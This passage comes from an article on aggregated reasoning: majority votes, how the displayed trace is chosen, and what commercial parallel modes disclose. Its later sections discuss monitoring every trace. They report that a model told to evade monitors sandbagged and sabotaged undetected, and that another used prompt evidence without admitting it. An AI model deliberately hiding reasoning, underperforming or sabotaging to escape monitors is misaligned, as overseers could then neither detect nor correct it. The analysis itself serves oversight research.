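1. Fix the whole procedure, including the prompt, the temperature, the number of traces, the aggregation rule and the way of breaking ties. Record the returned answer and the explanation shown with it.
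2. Prepare several edits to the input. Some should change what the explanation calls important, and others should change things it ignores.
3. Ask a person or a model to predict how often the system will return the same answer after each edit, first without the explanation and then with it.
4. Run the complete procedure many times on the original input and on each edited one, and compare the results with the predictions.

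Suppose the system is the 101-trace vote with the unmentioned hint, and deleting the hint lowers the rate at which it returns the hinted answer from 84% to 16%. A predictor who sees only the question might suspect that the hint influenced the answer and guess that the rate after deletion is 60%. One who also reads a displayed trace containing only factual arguments might guess 84%. Reading the trace would then increase the prediction error from 44 percentage points to 68, even if every sentence in the trace is true.

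After an edit, researchers have to rerun the whole procedure rather than just the displayed trace, because the edit can also affect later stages. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes several solutions in each round and passes a good one and a bad one on to the next. Deleting a hint could change which solutions the system passes on, and therefore the text that every later attempt starts from.

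### What the test costs

Karvonen and colleagues report that one investigation costs about $1 to $2, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper investigating model. Testing an aggregated answer costs much more because each response requires many traces. With 101 traces per vote and 30 votes on each of 11 inputs (the original and ten edits), the system writes 33,330 traces. Karvonen and colleagues give a price of $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus. At that price and 1,000 tokens per trace, the traces would cost about $830, or about $41 with five traces per vote.

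Thirty runs are enough to detect large changes but not small ones, because a measured rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points. Karvonen and colleagues therefore count an edit as effective only if it changes the rate by at least 50 points, and as ineffective only if the change is 15 points or less.

The traces in a plain majority vote are independent, so a researcher can simulate many votes from one large pool per input instead of generating new traces for each vote. Bahuguna estimated the accuracy of smaller votes by drawing subsets from the stored samples for each question. But the estimates can be imprecise even with a large pool. If 45% of 1,000 traces give an answer, its true share could be between about 42% and 48%, and its chance of winning a vote over 101 traces could be anywhere from 5% to 34%. The method also fails for tree search, because the score of one attempt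 affects which attempts come next.

Reading the model's internal activations would take less compute than rerunning the system, if it worked as well. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor three tools that translate activations into words or labeled features, but none improved its predictions over reading the transcript alone. The tools' output usually described both the edited feature and the behavior but almost never linked the two causally.

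### What the test cannot show

The test needs an edit that changes only one thing. A researcher can delete a professor's remark, but there is no sentence to delete if the model behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested. Karvonen and colleagues say their method cannot directly check such a case. They also filter out unstable behavior, such as a story's main character changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording, because no explanation could be expected to predict it.

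Good results in tests with planted hints may not carry over to ordinary questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved faithfulness by 35 points in those tests but by only 2 points on more general questions.

A correct prediction does not prove that the explanation describes the model's internal process, because an outside observer can also predict a model's behavior well by learning its habits. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits would change their own responses and each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so there was no sign that self-prediction drew on private knowledge.

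A prediction can also be wrong because of the predictor rather than the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor is a person or a language model, so the result depends on how well that predictor reasons. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open-ended explanations, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with specific claims that were often wrong.

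Testing one edit at a time can miss the causes of an overdetermined answer, as can deleting one winning trace. If either of two remarks in the prompt is enough to make the answer win the vote, an explanation that names both will seem wrong about each until the researcher deletes them together. The number of possible combinations of edits grows quickly with the number of edits.

The test also measures how often a system returns an answer, not why it did so on one occasion. Without the hint, the 101-trace vote still returns the hinted answer 16% of the time. Rerunning the vote can show that the hint made that answer much more likely, but not whether a particular batch that returned it with the hint would have returned a different answer without it.

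## Choosing what to show the reader

A system that has sampled 20 traces usually shows the user at most one. A majority vote selects the answer but doesn't choose among the traces that reached it, so the developer needs a second rule for which one to display.

### Random, highest-scored or most typical

The simplest rule is to draw a trace at random from the winning set, the traces that gave the returned answer. In the library problem, where 11 of 20 traces end in 72, the reader has a 55% chance of seeing the main route (96 − 24), a 27% chance of seeing the one that counts shelves, and an 18% chance of seeing one of the two traces whose errors cancel out. Over many questions, each route is shown in proportion to how often winning traces use it. But on a single question, the reader can't tell whether the displayed route is common or rare.

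A second rule is to show the trace that a verifier scores highest among those that reached the winning answer. With a good process verifier, this gives the reader a sound derivation, but top-scored traces are not typical, so the model will look more careful than it is.

A third rule shows the most typical trace. It comes from minimum Bayes risk decoding, a method from speech recognition and machine translation. A sentence has many acceptable translations, each with a tiny probability, so the system picks the candidate that is most similar on average to the others. For n traces and a similarity measure u, it picks

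y* = arg max_i (1/n) Σ_j u(y_i, y_j)

If u is 1 when two traces have the same final answer and 0 otherwise, the rule becomes a majority vote, and all 11 winning traces tie. To choose among them, u has to compare the reasoning. One option is Jaccard similarity, which is the number of steps two traces share divided by the number of distinct steps across both.

Suppose every trace except the three that count shelves starts with 8 × 12 = 96. A trace on the main route to 72 and a trace that ends in 62 then have the same average similarity to the whole batch, 0.52, because their groups are the same size and differ only in the last step. A system that picks the most typical trace in the whole batch could therefore show a trace that ends in 62 beside the answer 72. If it compares only the winning traces, the main route averages 0.58 and the other two groups average less than 0.3. The system then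 always shows the main route, so the reader never learns that other traces reached 72 in different ways.

Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, measure similarity inside the model. After each response, their system adds six special tokens and averages the model's internal representations of them into one embedding. Each response i then gets the score

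w_i = (1 / (N − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} exp(S_ij / 0.5)

where N is the number of responses and S_ij is the cosine similarity of embeddings i and j. The exponential gives close neighbors extra weight, so a few odd responses have little influence. The system returns the response with the highest score.

With ten responses per question, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 72.3% on six sets of short-answer questions using this method and 72.2% using an ordinary vote. The method also works on code and summaries, where a program can't match answers. It added at most 0.9% to the running time, while asking the model to pick the most consistent response added 7% to 18%.

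Oh and Lee also measured how often each method picked a response from the majority. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, their method did so 94.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for asking the model to choose the most consistent response. A developer who lets a model choose the trace should therefore check that the trace's answer matches the displayed one.

Oh and Lee trained the six tokens to give similar embeddings to responses with the same answer and different embeddings to responses with different answers. The selected response is therefore typical in its conclusion, but not necessarily in its reasoning. In the building-contract example, the traces that found no contract and those that found no breach all concluded "not liable", so this training would make their embeddings similar.

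### Reasoning-Aware Self-Consistency

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Aware Self-Consistency*, designed a method that chooses the answer and the displayed trace together:

1. The system samples one trace at a time and gives it a score s between 0 and 1.
2. It keeps the trace if the score is at least 0.5, and stops sampling once it has kept five.
3. It takes a weighted vote over the kept traces, with the scores as weights.
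4. It displays the highest-scored kept trace that ends in the winning answer.

Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, computes the score from ten features. Three concern the answer: whether it matches the previous trace's answer, whether any earlier trace gave it, and whether the program failed to read it. The other seven concern the reasoning. Three of these are its length, the number of steps, and whether the model admits a mistake. The remaining four measure the overlap in vocabulary between successive steps, and between the trace and the question, the previous trace, and all earlier traces.

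The method saves a lot of sampling. On sets of math questions, GPT-4 scored 87.5% with an average of 4.59 traces, the same as a vote over 40 traces. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 69.4% with an average of 6.62 traces, compared with 69.1% for the vote. The method did worse in some settings, such as symbolic puzzles with Vicuna-13B, where it scored 45.3% and the vote scored 47.3%. If the system always kept five traces before stopping, as the paper describes, the average could not be as low as 4.59, so some of these runs must have used a different setting.

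Despite its name, the method relies mostly on agreement between answers. Wan and colleagues trained the score to predict whether an answer is correct. The best predictor was whether an earlier trace had given the same answer, with a correlation of 0.40. No reasoning feature had a correlation stronger than 0.09 in either direction. The system averaged 55.5% on math with the answer features alone, 50.4% with the reasoning features alone, and 55.8% with both.

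The choice of displayed trace therefore depends partly on the order in which traces are drawn. The first trace to reach 72 can't match an earlier answer, so it will probably score lower than an identical trace drawn later. None of the features checks arithmetic, so a trace with the two canceling errors could be chosen.

Wan and colleagues call the selected trace the "most faithful" one, but they don't use the term as defined here. Ten annotators rated traces for 200 questions on two five-point scales, one for coherence and one for overall quality, where the top mark meant a clear, correct and fully justified response. The selected traces averaged 4.7, while randomly chosen traces with the correct answer averaged 4.0. In one problem, a man drives west for 5 hours and then east for 8, always at 18 mph. The selected trace subtracted 90 miles from 144 and scored 5, while the random trace was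 ambiguous and scored 2.

These ratings measure whether a trace is sound and easy to follow. The researchers did not change a step or plant a hint to test whether the answer depended on the text. They also compared the traces with reference solutions that annotators had rewritten, where necessary, to resemble human reasoning, and this comparison also favors plausible traces. The method would still help a reader who wants a clear argument for the answer, but its advantage may be smaller on new questions because the 200 used here came from the scoring model's training set.

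### Rewriting the end of a trace

In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) judge a trace by cutting it after 75% of its tokens, having the model write a new ending, and checking whether the answer is the same.

Correct answers came back more often than wrong ones for each of five reasoning models on each of four sets of math and science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B on the 2025 AIME, the rates were 95.5% for correct answers and 61.7% for wrong ones. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, a harder set, they were 66.0% and 22.3%. The smallest gap was 45.0% to 37.5%, for a 9-billion-parameter model.

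Iwase and colleagues use this signal to weight votes. An answer that appears in both the original and the rerun gets more weight than one that appears in only one of them. Suppose there are two possible answers and the correct one has probability π. When the rerun changes the answer, both answers get the same partial weight and cancel out, so only the repeated answers matter. Let r_C and r_W be the rates at which correct and wrong answers come back. With enough traces, the correct answer wins if π · r_C > (1 − π) · r_W, which is the same as

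π > r_W / (r_C + r_W)

With rates of 66.0% and 22.3%, the correct answer needs only about 25% of the original traces to win, compared with more than half in an ordinary vote. This is only a guide, because real questions usually have more than two possible answers. In the experiments, the method typically matched the best accuracy of a majority vote with a fifth to a quarter of the tokens.

A developer could also use the signal to choose which trace to display, by rerunning the ending of each winning trace several times and showing the trace whose reruns most often reach the same answer. If a trace in the library problem is rerun from just after it states that a quarter of 96 is 14, the new ending might give 82, which would count against the trace. But the new ending might instead correct the mistake and give 72, which would count in the trace's favor even though the displayed text still contains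 the error.

A stable answer is not evidence of faithfulness. A model that took its answer from a hint will probably give the same answer in the rerun, because the hint is still in the prompt. Wrong answers can also be stable, as the AIME figures show.

The rules would have these effects in the library problem:

| Rule | What the reader would see | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Random winning trace | Main route 55%, shelves 27%, canceling errors 18% | Whether the displayed route is common |
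| Highest score from a good process verifier | A sound trace on either valid route | How often the model errs on the way to 72 |
| Most typical winning trace | The main route | The other two routes |
| Reasoning-Aware Self-Consistency | Any of the three, depending on wording and order | That no feature checks the arithmetic |
| Prefix consistency | Probably a valid route | The endings that gave other answers |

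All five also hide the margin and the nine traces that lost the vote.

### Showing more than one trace

A fuller display does not have to be long. For the library problem, it could read:

> The answer is 72, which 11 of 20 attempts gave. Six attempts gave 62 and three gave 96. Of the 11, six subtracted a quarter of the books from 96, three counted the remaining shelves, and two made errors that canceled out. The best attempt for 62 calculated 96 − 24 − 10. Below is a random attempt from the largest group.

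The first line explains why the system returned 72, which no single trace can do. The second shows how much support each route had. The third gives the strongest trace that reached a different answer, and a careful reader can see that it subtracts the novels twice. The last line states the selection rule, so the reader knows whether the full trace is typical or hand-picked.

The second line would matter more for the building contract, where the lawyer would learn from it that neither ground for the verdict had majority support.

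These additions have drawbacks. Readers may take 11 out of 20 as a 55% chance that the answer is right, although Bahuguna found that agreement can be a poor guide to accuracy, so the display should label the figure as agreement between attempts. Someone, or more likely another model, also has to sort the traces into routes. Each route's share will depend on how finely the sorter divides the traces, just as the result of a premise vote depends on how the premises are worded. If a model comments on the dissenting trace, its comment may also be wrong.

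A display can also omit a cause even when every line in it is accurate. If a hint shifts the votes and no trace mentions it, the reader will see the resulting counts but not what caused the shift.

The experiments behind these selection rules didn't test whether fuller displays help people judge answers. Wan and colleagues' annotators rated single traces for clarity and correctness, and Oh and Lee measured accuracy without readers. The nearest evidence comes from research on search and verifiers. People felt they understood An and colleagues' explanations of a tree search, but Sun and colleagues' human graders missed many flaws in math solutions, so extra traces may only add errors that readers miss.

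A proper test would show some people the answer with one trace, others the same with vote counts, and others the dissenting trace as well. It would have to include both right and wrong answers, because a dissenting argument could help people reject a wrong answer but could also lead them to reject a right one.

### What users of commercial parallel modes see

OpenAI and Google both offer modes that follow several lines of thought to answer one question. A user might want to see the raw traces, a summary of them, or an account of how the system combined them, and the companies treat these differently.

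OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses parallel test-time compute (extra computation on several attempts at once). OpenAI's page for the earlier *o3-pro* discloses less and attributes that product's better answers only to "more compute to think harder".

Developers can switch on pro mode for the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models. In its guide to reasoning models, OpenAI writes that pro mode "aggregates the model work performed to produce the final answer" and charges for those tokens. "Aggregates" may refer only to how OpenAI adds up the bill. The description doesn't include the number of attempts or an aggregation rule, so a customer can't tell whether an answer came from a vote, a verifier, an aggregator model or something else.

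According to the guide, OpenAI does not return raw reasoning to developers, although it charges for it and reports how many tokens the model used. Developers can get a summary only if they ask for one. In pro mode, a summary would answer the reader's main question only if it covered the competing attempts and the reason for choosing between them.

OpenAI's separate *Multi-agent* mode discloses more. A root agent gives tasks to subagents, by default up to three at a time, and writes the final answer from their work. The aggregation rule is therefore public, with the root agent acting as an aggregator model. OpenAI labels each piece of output with the agent that wrote it, so a developer can keep the subagents' messages. OpenAI's sample program shows the user only the root agent's text and logs the rest.

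OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that messages between agents may contain grammar and spacing errors, and suggests a prompt reminding the agents that a person may read them. These messages contain what the agents chose to send, not their raw reasoning.

Deep Think is a parallel mode of Google's Gemini models. According to Google's description, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in 2025, Gemini can "generate many ideas at once and consider them simultaneously", and revise or combine them before it reaches the best answer. If the model combines ideas, the final answer may not come from any single idea. The description does not cover how the system decides which answer is best.

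By default, Gemini gives developers only its final output, according to Google's *Gemini thinking* page, but they can turn on summaries of the model's thoughts. Google used to show raw thoughts in AI Studio, its website for trying out models, and developers complained when it replaced them with summaries. In the forum thread *Massive Regression*, Google conceded that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed to correct prompts and check Gemini's assumptions.

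Companies have a commercial reason to keep raw traces private. OpenAI's guide mentions safeguards against distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs. But a company could withhold the traces and still publish the vote counts, the margin and the selection rule for each answer, because these give a rival almost nothing to train on.

### One trace or all of them for oversight

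An overseer reads traces to learn what the model might do, so a single trace in which the model plans to deceive someone is important even if its vote didn't affect the answer. For a user who wants to know why the system returned this answer, a reason that appears in one trace out of 20 is a minor detail.

Suppose one of the 11 winning traces states a troubling reason. Showing one winning trace at random would reveal it 9% of the time. Reading five of the 11 at random would find it 45% of the time, and only reading all 11 guarantees finding it. If the troubling trace supported a losing answer, a display drawn from the winning traces would never show it. A rule that prefers typical traces will also tend to hide the troubling trace, because it is unusual. Selecting traces with a verifier that gives such reasoning low scores will tend to hide it too.

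A monitor therefore needs every trace, including the losing ones, along with any text an aggregator model wrote. The monitor is usually another language model, so reading 20 traces mainly takes computing time. Reading more traces also produces more false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless traces, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one trace in about 18% of harmless batches of 20.

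A monitor that reads every trace can still miss problems. OpenAI tested its monitor for coding agents on 21 real internal transcripts that the company had labeled as serious misbehavior, and 97.6% of the monitor's ratings were at that level or higher. On 63 borderline transcripts, the figure was 69%.

### Do developers test monitorability in parallel modes?

Monitorability is how well a monitor can infer facts about a model's behavior from its reasoning. OpenAI measured it for GPT-5.5 by giving another model, GPT-5 Thinking, either the trace alone, the actions and final outputs alone, or all of these. The monitor did substantially better when it could read the trace than when it saw only the actions and outputs, and longer traces generally helped.

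For the Pro setting, OpenAI generally treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies". It tested Pro separately where it thought parallel computation could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. Pro was clearly more capable on some of these tests, scoring 39.3% on a set of biochemistry tests, compared with 32.3% for GPT-5.5. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Pro scored 81.7%, just above the experts' 80%, while GPT-5.5 scored below the experts. The monitorability results are for GPT-5.5, so under its general policy OpenAI treats them as proxies for Pro too.

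Whether a monitor's test results on single traces apply to many attempts depends on what the monitor reads. If the attempts are independent, each has the same distribution as a single trace, so a monitor that reads each one separately should do as well per trace as it did in the test. The results do not carry over to a monitor that reads only a selected trace or a summary, because the test did not include the selection. They also do not cover attempts that respond to each other.

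OpenAI's controllability test shows how selection could matter. It measures how often a model can follow instructions about the form of its trace, such as avoiding certain words, because a model that can do this might also be able to hide its reasoning. GPT-5.5 succeeded only 0.2% of the time on traces 50,000 characters long. If 100 independent attempts each had that chance, at least one would succeed about 18% of the time, and a selection rule that happened to favor such traces would show it to the reader. A monitor with all 100 traces could still read the 99 or so that did not succeed.

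In one of OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 on health questions, the monitor had to judge whether the model had used a piece of evidence in the prompt. The monitor sometimes mistook an answer that the model had only considered for the one it had chosen. This weakness also matters for parallel modes, because a batch of traces that disagree contains many such rejected answers. A monitor that reads those traces together would therefore need the vote count and the returned answer as well.

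In the other test, the prompt contained a patient's own diagnosis. GPT-5.5 discussed it with caution and did not visibly cite it as evidence, so the monitor reasonably concluded that the model had not used it. Yet across many runs, the model was more likely to answer with that diagnosis when the prompt included it. OpenAI attributes this to lower faithfulness. Even a monitor with every trace for one prompt could miss this influence, because detecting it requires comparing answers across prompts.

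Later models have made the issue more pressing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests that gave the model such instructions, and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

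If incriminating statements become rarer, reading only one trace becomes riskier. Suppose a model with a bad motive used to state it in 10% of its traces and now does so in 5%. Someone who reads one trace per question has a 5% chance of seeing the motive stated, while a monitor that reads 20 independent traces still has a 64% chance, down from 88%.

OpenAI monitors more than users can see. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company monitors all internal use of Astra that involves tools, including the full chains of thought, and the system can alert people who can stop the work. OpenAI has added a similar system for customers' use of Astra with tools. If this monitoring includes every attempt behind an aggregated answer, it covers the material that a displayed trace leaves out. A pro-mode answer to a math question that uses no tools would fall outside the policy as OpenAI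 describes it.

Developers could test parallel modes by running the same monitorability tests on the complete system, with one monitor reading what the user sees and another reading every attempt. The difference between their scores would measure how much the selection and the summary hide.
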